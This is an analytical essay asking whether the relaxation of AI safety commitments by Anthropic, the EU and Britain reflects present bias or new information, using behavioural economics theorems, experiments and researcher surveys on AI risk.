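In week 4, before repeating the exercise, the researchers offered participants a commitment device that raised the chance that their advance plan would count from 10 to 90 per cent. When it was free, 59 per cent took it. In the first round these people had cut their early work by 3.58 tasks on average, against 0.89 for those who declined, so the device tended to appeal to those who needed it most. But when choosing it meant giving up 25 cents, 91 per cent of participants preferred to stay flexible.

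A β of 0.89 is mild. It reverses a plan only if the cost is more than 89 per cent of the benefit. With a cost of 6, the laboratory in the example would abandon a slowdown with a benefit between 6 and about 6.7, but go through with one that yields 10. If organisations are no more biased than these participants, present bias can explain why they dropped promises they thought barely worth making, but not why they dropped ones they thought clearly worthwhile.

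The bias may be stronger outside that experiment, because each choice in it had less than a one-in-ten chance of counting. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to count. A laboratory that stops a training run is likewise certain to lose the time.

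People can borrow or draw on savings, so changing the date of a payment need not change when they spend the money. Similarly, investors can cover the revenue gap when a well-funded AI company delays a launch, but the company can't recover the weeks its engineers spend on security. By this reasoning, present bias should show up more in decisions about effort, such as building safeguards or drafting a law, than in decisions about income.

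### Can an organisation be present-biased?

These experiments tested individuals, whereas companies, governments and the European Union made the promises at issue. The leaders of these organisations can be present-biased, and Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that a group can behave as if it were present-biased even when none of its members is.

Suppose two directors run a laboratory together and have equal say. Both discount exponentially, one by a factor of 0.9 per period and the other by 0.5. The weight the group gives to a gain or loss is the average of their two weights.

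| Periods away | Patient director | Impatient director | Group | Group weight as a share of the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The group discounts the first period of delay most heavily, and the figure in the last column rises towards 0.9. If the group discounted exponentially, every figure in that column would be the same. The impatient director gives so little weight to distant events that the patient one mostly determines how the group values them.

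Suppose the two directors are considering a slowdown that costs 6 in one period and yields 8.2 in the next. On the day it falls due, it is worth −6 + 0.9 × 8.2 = +1.38 to the patient director and −6 + 0.5 × 8.2 = −1.9 to the impatient one. The total is negative, so together they reject it. One period earlier, each director discounts that value by their own factor, which gives +1.24 and −0.95. The total is then positive, so together they favour it. The decision reverses even though neither director's preferences have changed, because the impatient director's objection doubles when the slowdown falls due, while the patient director's support grows only slightly.

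A group like this can also turn against a plan before the sacrifice is due, which cannot happen under the β-δ formula. If the slowdown yields 7.6 instead of 8.2, the two directors favour it from two periods away but oppose it from one period away.

Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of members' preferences, even with unequal weights, is present-biased if at least two members with nonzero weight have different discount factors and all members value outcomes within a period alike. More generally, they prove that if a method of combining preferences into a single measure of value is time-consistent and never overrules a unanimous group, it must follow one member's discount factor and ignore members who discount differently.

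A group that agrees on a compromise discount factor can end up rejecting a change that every member wants, as an example from Jackson and Yariv shows. One member cares only about the first of three periods, another cares about all three equally, and a planner averages their discount factors to get 0.5. A proposed change adds 1 unit in the first period, removes 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Each member values the change at 1, but the planner values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it.

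Directors could differ in this way without differing in temperament. Dean points out in *Time Preferences* (2022) that someone who believes the world has a fixed probability of ending in each period will discount exponentially for that reason alone. Colleagues at an AI laboratory may well disagree about that probability.

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which 60 people at the University of California, Los Angeles chose between payments for a group of three. The researchers assigned discount factors to the group's members by varying what coloured tokens were worth to each, so nobody actually had to wait. Three quarters of the participants were present-biased, in that they sometimes chose the earlier payment when it was immediate but the later one when both were further off. Only one of the 60 was consistent throughout. Without a real wait, temptation cannot have caused the pattern.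 It came from trading off the interests of people with unequal patience, although the experiment doesn't show how often real boards make such trade-offs.

The two directors reverse their decision because they weigh how strongly each of them feels, as people do when they bargain. Boards and parliaments often vote instead. If the two directors and a third colleague decided by simple majority, nobody's vote would change between the two dates, because each of them is either for the slowdown or against it throughout. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting has a different problem, which is that with enough options a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their account of present bias therefore suits a management team, or the negotiations behind a law, better than a final vote. The theorem doesn't apply to a company in which one person decides everything, where any present bias would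 depend on that person's own psychology.

Jackson and Yariv have in mind groups such as company boards and legislators setting budgets. They wrote more than a decade before the AI commitments and do not discuss AI, so applying their theorem to those commitments is an extrapolation.

### The European deadline

The EU's high-risk duties are the best test of the timing prediction because they had fixed start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have started.

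The six-day gap is weak evidence of present bias, because any postponement had to take effect before the deadline, whatever the motive. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the negotiators intended to adopt their deal before 2 August for that reason. The date of the original proposal is a better guide to when support for the deadline weakened. That was 19 November 2025, more than eight months before the duties were due. The β-δ formula can explain a change that early only if some of the costs had already begun, and some had, since firms and governments needed to prepare. The early date is easier to explain if the decision came from a group whose members differ in patience, because such a group can turn against a plan in advance.

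The European Commission said it made the proposal because national authorities and the bodies that assess products were late, and because high-risk systems lacked guidance, compliance tools and harmonised standards, which turn a law's general requirements into procedures a firm can follow. It warned that these delays could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for the missing standards and support.

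Belief updating explains the delay if those problems surprised lawmakers. But if lawmakers could have foreseen them when they chose August 2026, little had changed by the time they abandoned the plan, and present bias becomes more plausible.

The lateness of the standards was at least partly foreseeable. The European Commission first requested them in 2023, before the Act became law, so it could follow the work from the start. In a newsletter post, Smith thought they were unlikely to be adopted until 2026, because the timetable was already tight, a very large and diverse committee had to reach consensus, and some areas had no established practice to write down. Smith also noted that European standards had run late before. The post may have appeared after lawmakers settled the date, so it isn't proof that anyone warned them in time. But lawmakers could see in early 2024 that the subject was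 new and that earlier standards had been late, even if they couldn't tell how long this delay would last.

The burden on firms was even easier to foresee, since the law existed to impose duties on them. The Commission was describing an extra burden caused by the missing standards and late authorities, so this reason was new only to the extent that those delays were.

The strongest evidence for present bias is that many governments were late to name the bodies that would enforce the Act. They had until August 2025, and many missed that deadline, according to Hanane Taidi, director general of an association of companies that assess compliance (Euronews, 2025). Setting up an authority takes work now and brings benefits much later, so it is the kind of task a present-biased government puts off. A few months after the deadline, the Commission cited the missing authorities as a reason to delay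 the rules. The lack of preparation was real, but governments had partly caused it themselves, so it hardly counts as outside news that disrupted a sound plan.

Honest over-optimism would produce the same record. A legislature can expect standards to take two years, find that they take much longer, and correct its forecast without placing special weight on the present.

The rest of the amending law only partly fits present bias. Lawmakers delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, which were due first, by 16 months, and those for AI built into other products, due a year later, by 12. The longer delay for the nearer duties fits present bias, but the later duties were delayed too, and missing standards could explain both delays. Lawmakers also added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the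 Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists these as applying from 2 December 2026, only about four months after the law took effect. A present-biased legislature should be wary of new duties that take effect so soon, but these cost most firms little and brought politicians immediate credit, so they are only weak evidence against present bias.

Nobody yet knows whether the EU will postpone the duties again. The Commission at first proposed a floating date: the duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). Member states objected that the criteria were unclear. Some asked what would happen if the tools weren't ready under the new timetable either (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*).

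Lawmakers adopted the outer limits as fixed dates instead. A fixed date is a somewhat better commitment device because the Commission can't change it by withholding its confirmation, but lawmakers can still amend it, as they did the first. If they postpone the duties again after the standards are finished, present bias will look much more likely, because they will have lost their main excuse, whereas a second delay while the standards are still missing would be weaker evidence.

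Britain's promised frontier AI bill had still not appeared in September 2026, and the delay already looks like a series of postponements. A minister who sincerely intends to start next year would produce this pattern, but so would one who doesn't intend to start at all, since they can repeat the promise without giving anything up.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's version 2.2 matches the timing prediction more closely than anything in Europe. The company could have revised its level-3 security standard at any time, but it left the standard unchanged for seven months. Then, eight days before first releasing a model under the standard, it removed many insiders from the threats the standard covered. But any company is likely to read a rule most carefully when it is about to apply it.

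Anthropic's stated reason was that the few employees capable of theft mattered little compared with widespread misuse. It could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard, since it presumably knew in October 2024 roughly how many such employees it had, and it had been worrying about misuse by outsiders since 2023. Perhaps it only saw the point after months of building security controls and learning which ones added little safety. That would count as belief updating, even though nothing outside the company had changed.

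The revision also fits the pattern expected from present bias. Protection against insiders takes engineers' time, which a company cannot borrow, and Anthropic cut that obligation as it came due. For another nine months it kept its headline promise to pause, which did not yet require it to give anything up.

The end of the pause promise in February 2026 is harder to interpret, because outsiders do not know how soon the promise would have required a pause. But its replacement, a promise to delay, applies only to much more capable models. A present-biased company might well drop a commitment that was getting closer to taking effect and make a similar one that would take effect later.

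Anthropic's handling of commitment devices is compatible with present bias only if the company was unaware of its bias. A company that doubted its future resolve would have strengthened the undertaking to manage its finances for a pause, because that undertaking made the promise to pause easier to keep. Anthropic dropped it, and one of its board members later spoke against binding the company in advance. A company with no present bias might have done the same.

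## Why a changed plan does not by itself show present bias

A planner may change its plan because it is present-biased or because it has learned something new. In most revision data, meaning observations of what an actor planned in advance and what it chose when it could revise the plan, these two reasons are impossible to tell apart. Anthropic's narrowed security standard and the European postponement both look like sincere plans that were relaxed as the burden of keeping them became immediate, but new information could also explain them.

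### What revision data can rule out

In a 2021 working paper, published in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky worked out what such data can prove. In their setup, an analyst records how someone ranks a set of options at time 0 and again at time 1, when the person may have learned something new, such as how busy the week will be. The second ranking depends on what the person has learned, and the analyst knows exactly how often each possible ranking occurs, as if she had watched the same person in the same situation infinitely many times. No real study has data close to this complete, so a test that fails here will also fail on real data.

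The analyst wants to know whether a time-consistent planner could have produced the data. Such a planner assigns a value to each option in each possible situation, knows how likely each situation is, and ranks the options in advance by their average value. At time 1, it picks the best option for the situation that has arisen.

Their first theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as the length of a pause in months. It assumes that preferences at time 1 are single-peaked, meaning that one point on the line is best and options get worse the further they are from it in either direction. A choice between only two options, such as slowing down or not, always meets this condition. An analyst who knows the person's full advance ranking can reject time-consistent planning only if the person preferred one option to another in advance and then prefers the other in every situation that can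 arise. The published version by Strack and Taubinsky still includes this result.

Reversals rule out a time-consistent planner only if the person always reverses. Suppose the analyst knows only that a laboratory planned a three-month pause, and nothing more about how it ranked the options in advance. If the laboratory would later choose a shorter pause in 99 situations out of 100, but three months or more in the other, a time-consistent planner could still have done the same. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study whose data pass this test. The snack experiment falls well short, since a fifth of the participants still took the healthy snack on the day.

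### Why so little counts as proof

A ranking shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so the analyst has to allow for any strength of preference. A laboratory that drops its plan to slow down 99 times out of 100 could therefore still have made a sensible plan. If slowing down is worth −1 in each of those 99 situations and +100 in the remaining one, its average value is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = +0.01. The plan can be justified this way unless slowing down is worse in every situation, because then there is no gain to offset the losses.

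With more options, the values must fit every pair at once, so the proof becomes geometrical. Strack and Taubinsky compare two sets, one containing every assignment of values that fits the advance ranking and the other containing every set of average values that fits the later rankings. Any point in both sets describes a time-consistent planner whose preferences explain the data. If the sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them, and its position gives two lotteries over the options. The first lottery is at least as good as the second under every assignment that fits the advance ranking, while the second is at least as good as the first under every set of averages that fits the later rankings. At least one of these preferences is strict.

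Strack and Taubinsky still have to reduce the two lotteries to two plain options. They start with the option ranked last in advance. If it later beats some other option in every situation, that pair is the certain reversal they need. If it doesn't, single-peaked preferences let them lower its average value as far as they like without changing the average of any other option. It then plays no part in separating the two sets, so they can drop it and repeat the step with the remaining options.

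This can fail when preferences are not single-peaked. They construct a case with six options in which no two options are certain to reverse in ranking. Yet an equal chance of three of the options is better in advance than an equal chance of the other three, and worse in every later situation. So an analyst can sometimes reject consistency without a certain reversal between two options. They think, however, that rejecting consistency is not much easier in general.

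Rare, large payoffs are normal in catastrophic risk, though using them to explain a changed plan may seem contrived for snacks, since few people ever want a salad that much. Someone can think a pause is a good bet because a disaster, though unlikely, would be enormous. In most cases, the evidence then turns out to be reassuring and the pause looks like a waste.

### A slowdown worth planning and worth dropping

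Strack and Taubinsky illustrate the point with a snack example that can be adapted to a slowdown. Suppose a laboratory plans at time 0 to slow down at time 1, after it has received new evidence about its models. With probability 0.2 the evidence shows danger, and slowing is worth +5. With probability 0.8 it does not, and slowing is worth −1. At time 0, the expected value of slowing is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.2, so the plan is right. The laboratory will still drop the plan 80 per cent of the time, even though it has no present bias and its beliefs are correct throughout. If it had announced that it would slow only if the evidence showed danger, it would have kept its commitment in every case.

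Splitting the payoffs by date shows how little this behaviour reveals about β. Suppose slowing always lowers a laboratory's payoff by 1 at time 1, and raises it by 6 at time 2 only if the danger is real. At time 1, β shrinks the 6 but not the 1, so a laboratory that sees danger slows down if 6β is greater than 1. Every laboratory with a β above one sixth therefore makes the same plan and drops it in the same cases. No number of observations of this choice would reveal even a β of 0.2, which would be an extreme bias.

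Strack and Taubinsky also reproduce the lopsided switching of the snack experiment without any bias. In their example, each person has a 0.8 probability of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 and a 0.2 probability of preferring the healthy one by 5. Suppose 62 per cent of people know in advance which snack they will prefer. The other 38 per cent don't, so they choose the healthy snack in advance because it is better on average. Then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 per cent, choose the healthy snack in advance, but only 20 per cent do on the day, and everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy. An analyst who sees many relaxations of AI commitments and hardly any tightenings therefore can't infer present bias from the direction alone.

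Over-optimism is just as hard to establish. The time-consistent planner in the theorem has correct beliefs, so if that planner can explain the data, nothing in the data shows that anyone was too hopeful. That applies to the European lawmakers and their timetable for technical standards. (Records of their forecasts would help, because well-founded beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction.)

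### Ten laboratories, one draw

The number of relaxations does not make up for the ambiguity of each. Strack and Taubinsky's analyst can learn the frequencies by watching many identical people, but only if each person's news is independent of everyone else's. AI laboratories' news is not independent, because they read the same research, watch the same elections and often find the same things in their tests.

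In the slowdown example, suppose ten laboratories all see the same evidence. With probability 0.8, it shows no danger and all ten drop their plans. If each had seen independent evidence, the chance of all ten dropping their plans would have been 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. An analyst who treats the ten decisions as independent, rather than as a single draw, will therefore think that they need a special explanation, even though this was the most likely outcome.

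Real laboratories also have private information, so ten of them provide somewhere between one and ten independent observations. If the correlation between any two were 0.5, ten laboratories would provide about as much information about the average as two independent ones. Successive relaxations by a single company are no more independent unless new evidence arrived between them.

### What the estimates of β depend on

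An analyst who can't reject time consistency might still hope to estimate β. The table shows most of the cases behind Strack and Taubinsky's wide range of estimates for the worker who plans to do half of a task early and does 45 per cent. The cases assume that the cost of effort rises with either the square or the cube of the amount done, and each also matches the spread around the average (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points).

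| What the worker learns before revising the plan | β if cost rises with the square | β if cost rises with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| How costly effort is in both periods, with independent and equally variable costs | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How costly later effort is, having known the early cost from the start | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How costly early effort is, and nothing about the later cost | 0.72 | 0.41 |
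| How costly early effort is, where later costs move with it but more strongly | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How costly early effort is, where later costs move with it but more weakly | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The estimates change because costs in this example are usually a little below their average and occasionally far above it. If the worker learns about the later cost, it usually turns out to be below average, so even an unbiased worker tends to shift work to the later period. This shift accounts for much of the drop to 45 per cent, so bias explains less of it. If the worker instead learns about the early cost, that too is usually below average. An unbiased worker would then do more than half of the work early, so doing only 45 per cent implies a stronger bias.

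Earlier studies mostly made the assumption in the first row, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the others. The supplement to Strack and Taubinsky's published version keeps the formulas, which also show that the estimate of β can fall below 0.15 or rise above 8.17. The estimate grows without bound as the link between early and later costs approaches one for one from one side, and shrinks towards zero as the link approaches it from the other.

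Outsiders have the same gap in knowledge about Anthropic's security standard. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the company's engineers may have learned that protection against insiders was expensive to build immediately, or that it would be easier to build later with better tools. Each discovery would imply a different amount of remaining present bias, and outsiders don't know which, if either, the engineers made.

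### Why demand for commitment does not settle it

Demand for a commitment device may suggest present bias without proving it. Augenblick and colleagues found that people who accepted a free device had cut their early work more than those who declined it. Strack and Taubinsky confirmed this difference when they reanalysed the data. In the first round, the average individual estimate of β was 0.86 for people who took the device and 0.96 for those who declined.

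However, allowing for news that arrives between the two choices makes the range of possible values far wider. Excluding the top and bottom tenth of estimates, β could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.11 for people who took the device and from 0.73 to 1.13 for those who declined it, so those who declined could even be the more biased group.

They also compared each person's estimated present bias in the first round with their estimate in the second. The correlation was −0.08, and the true value was unlikely to be higher than 0.15. People who looked present-biased in the first round were not noticeably more likely than others to look present-biased in the second. Stable differences in bias therefore accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in how people revised their plans.

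In the slowdown example, refusing a commitment device is poor evidence of whether a laboratory is present-biased. A promise to slow whatever happens is worth +0.2 to an unbiased laboratory, while staying free to wait for the evidence is worth 0.2 × 5 = +1, so it refuses to be bound. For a laboratory with a β of 0.5, both values are halved, so it refuses too. A laboratory gains from binding itself only if its β is below one sixth, so that it would never slow when the time came, and it knows this about itself. A promise that applies only when the evidence shows danger would leave the other laboratories no worse off. They would have no reason to refuse it, so accepting it wouldn't distinguish biased laboratories from unbiased ones either.

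Accepting a commitment device is not clear evidence of present bias. Strack and Taubinsky cite research in which some people took up commitment contracts because they were confused. People who give extra weight to the future (a β above 1) are also time-inconsistent and might want to bind themselves.

### Finishing late

The European governments that were late to name their AI Act enforcers looked like procrastinators. Researchers have tried to measure present bias from how close to a deadline people finish a job, but Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that this doesn't work unless the researcher already knows how the burden of the job varies.

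In Heidhues and Strack's model, someone must complete a task by a deadline or face a penalty, and how burdensome the task is varies at random from day to day. Early on, the person can wait for an easier day because many chances remain. Near the deadline few are left, so they settle for a harder one. The chance that someone who hasn't yet finished will do so on a given day therefore never falls as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias. Heidhues and Strack also prove that if the analyst doesn't know how the burden varies, any pattern in which this chance never falls fits any values of the present-bias parameter β and the discount factor δ, whether the person is fully aware of the bias or entirely unaware of it.

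One of their examples is a parking fine due within thirty days. They compare an unbiased driver with a present-biased one whose β is 0.8 and whose daily costs follow a slightly different distribution. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has just over a 73 per cent chance of paying then, and their chances differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

In another example the person is unbiased (β = 1), and the analyst knows the mean and spread of the payoffs but guesses the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the guess, she estimates β at between 0.56 and 0.82. With the best-fitting guess, she concludes that β is about 0.82 and that the person is unaware of the bias. Gathering more data does not fix the error, and in a variant where the true β is 0.9, her estimates eventually move further from the truth as the number of periods grows.

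These results hold even though every day's cost in the model is drawn from the same distribution, which makes it easier to infer preferences from timing. A government's cost of setting up an authority changes with elections, budgets and the arrival of guidance from Brussels. If costs can change in any way, any timing is trivially consistent with any preferences.

Heidhues and Strack also find that in their model, even someone who knows they are present-biased never wants an earlier deadline, because each extra day is another chance that the task will be easy. So if a government never asked for a tighter timetable, that does not show either that it was unbiased or that it was unaware of its bias.

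### Three properties that usually get treated as one

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki ask all their questions at one sitting, so no news can arrive between the answers. But a single sitting can show only how someone ranks future options today. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) separates three properties that are easy to confuse.

- **Stationarity:** at any one sitting, the choice between two dated payments depends on the gap between the dates and not on how far off both are.
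- **Time invariance:** someone who faces the same choice at the same distance decides the same way in September as in March.
- **Time consistency:** someone ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever they have to choose.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting assumes time invariance, since β and δ are the same at every date, so in that model stationarity and time consistency either both hold or both fail. Someone who shows extra impatience for immediate rewards when choosing on a single date will then also abandon plans later. This inference is not valid if time invariance fails.

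Halevy tested all three with economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and up to $110 a week later, and between the same amounts in four and five weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 61 were time-inconsistent. But 25 of those had stationary preferences, so a single session would have shown nothing unusual. Another 15 students had non-stationary preferences but kept to their plans. Only three fitted the standard pattern of time-invariant preferences with extra impatience for immediate money.

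Halevy suggests that some of the students who changed their minds were short of cash. Of the 37 who became more impatient when the date came, 18 had taken every immediate payment on at least one list. He classifies choices regardless of their cause, so a student who switches to the earlier payment after running out of money counts as time-inconsistent, even though they might have said in advance that they would want the money sooner in that case. But the experiment may understate how common present bias is, because it used money, and Augenblick and colleagues found much less bias over money than over work.

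Time invariance is the least plausible of the three properties for an AI laboratory. Anthropic's rivals and political environment changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic may have become more impatient about every date, near and far, which would be enough to make it abandon an old promise even if it gave the present no special weight.

People may also revise their choices because they follow a rule. *When Fair Isn't Fair* reports an experiment in which subjects most often chose the option that seemed fair beforehand, then switched to the one that produced a fair outcome. Their contingent plans and demand for commitment suggested that most were consistently applying a simple rule of fairness. Similarly, a laboratory unwilling to carry more than its fair share of a burden could support a slowdown in advance, then abandon it after learning which other laboratories had slowed.

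### What revisions still suggest

Strack and Taubinsky still recommend updating cautiously on revision data, because they doubt it is a coincidence that people in most studies revise towards whatever is more immediately gratifying. Evidence from rural Malawi supports them. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues let people revise earlier choices about when to receive money. Those who had shown present bias in an earlier survey moved more money towards the present, and so did those whose first possible payment was closer. The researchers had set that closeness at random, so its effect can't be due to differences in the kind of household choosing. They also found little sign that household shocks explained the revisions.

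That is about the best evidence revisions can provide, but it depends on an independent measure of bias and a randomly assigned date, and nobody has either for an AI laboratory or a legislature.

### Putting a price on the slowdown

Choices alone do not identify the bias because they show only which option someone prefers. Strack and Taubinsky show that the analyst can measure β if they can also learn how strongly the person prefers that option, in units of something whose value does not change between the two dates.

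In the slowdown example, suppose a laboratory states its price for slowing down at time 1, meaning how much it would give up at time 2 to do so. A negative price is the amount someone would have to pay the laboratory at time 2. The laboratory with a β of 0.5 weighs the slowdown's cost of 1 as heavily as 2 units at time 2, but only once that cost is immediate.

| | Price at time 0 | Price at time 1 if there is danger | Price at time 1 if there is none | Average price at time 1 |
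|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | +0.2 | +5 | −1 | 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.2 |
| β = 0.5 | +0.2 | +4 | −2 | 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 |

The two laboratories make the same plan and the same final choices, but the unbiased laboratory's average price stays the same while the biased one's falls by one unit. News can raise or lower the price in any particular case, but it can't change the average for an unbiased planner with correct beliefs.

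Strack and Taubinsky point to an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin that uses this principle. Participants said how much unpleasant work they would do for various sums of money, to be paid later. Someone with a β below 1 asks for 1/β times as much, on average, when the work is due immediately. The sums were small, so a participant's need for money was unlikely to depend on how tiresome the work seemed that day. With large sums and dates far apart, changes in people's finances may alter what the money is worth to them.

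The yardstick can also be something other than money. Strack and Taubinsky suggest having people revise the plan soon after making it and using something much further in the future as the yardstick, such as work due in a year, because a week's news will hardly affect how anyone feels about that work.

Even with prices, repeated observations are needed, because the comparison is between averages and one laboratory on one occasion provides only one draw. A single observation would be enough if the laboratory had named a price for each outcome in advance. Both laboratories in the table would have said beforehand that slowing was worth 5 if the evidence showed danger. Once the evidence did show danger, the biased laboratory would offer only 4.

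A suitable yardstick for a laboratory is hard to find. The value of its shares and computing power depends on how fast AI advances and what rivals do, and news about either also changes the case for slowing. Cash is little better, because the sums at stake in a pause are large and a company's need for cash depends on its latest funding round and its next training run. Engineers' time a year ahead would be a reasonable choice in most industries, but a laboratory that expects its models to take over routine engineering will revalue that time with every new result. Even money paid ten years from now is doubtful, since someone who becomes convinced that AI may cause a catastrophe has less reason to care about payments due after it.

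Measuring β from small decisions avoids some of these problems. A laboratory could state what an extra week of testing for a minor model is worth in money from a later year's budget, and the sum would be too small for its overall finances to affect the answer. It also makes such decisions often enough to average over them. But this β would describe the managers who make routine decisions, and the board might weigh the present differently when deciding whether to stop the company's main project.

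Money is a better unit for a state, because a few million means about the same to a large treasury from one year to the next. But the ministers who decide are not spending their own money, and the parliamentary time they do spend becomes more valuable as an election approaches. Civil service posts a few years ahead are probably the best unit available. A ministry would be showing something close to present bias if it would give up twenty future posts to have an AI regulator running by next year, but only five when the work of setting it up is about to start, provided that nothing had changed its view of the regulator in the meantime.

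## The case that beliefs about the risk changed

Actors had a lot to learn about AI between 2023 and 2026, and different discoveries could have changed their minds. Learning that the risk was lower than they had thought is only one of these, though people often use it as shorthand for belief updating.

### Four things an actor might have learned

Suppose the laboratory that loses 6 and gains 10 by slowing down faces a 20 per cent chance of a disaster whose harm is 100. Slowing down would halve that chance, which accounts for the gain of 10.

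| What the laboratory learns | In the example | Value of slowing now | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is smaller | The chance is 10%, not 20% | −6 + 5 = −1 | Drop the slowdown, and perhaps other safeguards too |
| The danger is further off | The chance is the same, but the disaster is at least ten years away | +4, but waiting is worth at least as much | Postpone the slowdown |
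| The promised safeguard is harder to build | The slowdown has to last twice as long | −12 + 10 = −2 | Look for a cheaper safeguard |
| Slowing would achieve less | It removes a quarter of the chance, not half | −6 + 5 = −1 | Look for something that works better |

The laboratory thinks the risk is lower only in the first row. In the last two rows, it may be as worried as before, or more worried. If actors relaxed their commitments because they thought the danger was smaller, estimates of the danger should have fallen in surveys, official assessments or the companies' own tests.

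### The argument that the fears were overstated

*The AI safety movement is waning* (Capelouto, 2024) summarised a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought the movement had peaked with the 2023 call for a six-month pause and was now dead. Cowen wrote that many of AI's past sceptics had become more optimistic, and that innovation was the best way to make AI safer. Nobody had settled the safety issues of computers or the printing press before inventing them, and he thought nobody could have. His argument is about the value of slowing as well as the danger, because if engineers make a technology safe by using it and fixing what goes wrong, a pause mostly delays the fixes.

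The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". They wrote that a model can improve quickly in the laboratory, but people and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it, which leaves time to respond. Their argument is mainly that the largest effects are further off. Others doubt that a clever model would lead to a catastrophe. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared designing a pathogen to building with Legos without instructions. He said the order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place.

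The sceptics could also point out that laboratories went on to train many models stronger than GPT-4 and no catastrophe followed. This was strong evidence against the most urgent warnings but weak evidence against the rest. Someone who in early 2023 saw a 10 per cent chance of disaster, spread evenly over twenty years, should have lowered that estimate to about 9.1 per cent after two years without one. If they had put the whole 10 per cent on those two years, they should have lowered it to zero.

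Officials also changed their tone. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. Neither government published a lower estimate of the danger. Vance's warning was about the harm regulation could do, and someone can decide that harm is too great without having learned anything new about AI. The Seoul summit had already drawn far fewer attendees than Bletchley, as Capelouto noted, but this shows that interest had fallen, not that people thought AI was less dangerous.

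### What researchers believed

The best measure of belief at specific dates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them, among other things, how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or take away people's control over their future in a way that is "similarly permanent and severe". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for October 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for December 2024.

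The doubled median overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose by only about two points. Still, neither figure fell during the fourteen months in which Anthropic widened its escape clause and the British government delayed its bill.

The same researchers also thought human-level AI was getting closer. Their aggregate date for when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Their dates for automating every occupation were much later, but also moved closer, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap between the two latest answers, so neither date deserves much trust. The shift toward earlier dates is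 more believable, since it appeared under both wordings.

One figure in the series did fall. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human-level AI having an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, dropped from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* covered the 2023 wave. But AI Impacts recruited at two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, so some of the fall may come from asking different people. The 2023 and 2024 waves both drew on six venues, and the extinction estimates rose between them.

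The results depend heavily on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the extinction question was 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. In the 2024 wave, about 10 per cent of the researchers invited responded, and the organisers think that staff of frontier companies were under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. However, nearly everyone who took part in 2023 answered questions that mentioned extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

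Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assume an existential-risk perspective. His objection counts against the level of the estimates more than against the trend, because questions that consistently push estimates up can still show whether the estimates have changed. To avoid leading questions, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reads the answers as a sign that most are not worried about extinction. But a person can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something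 else, and a survey done once can't show that anyone became less worried.

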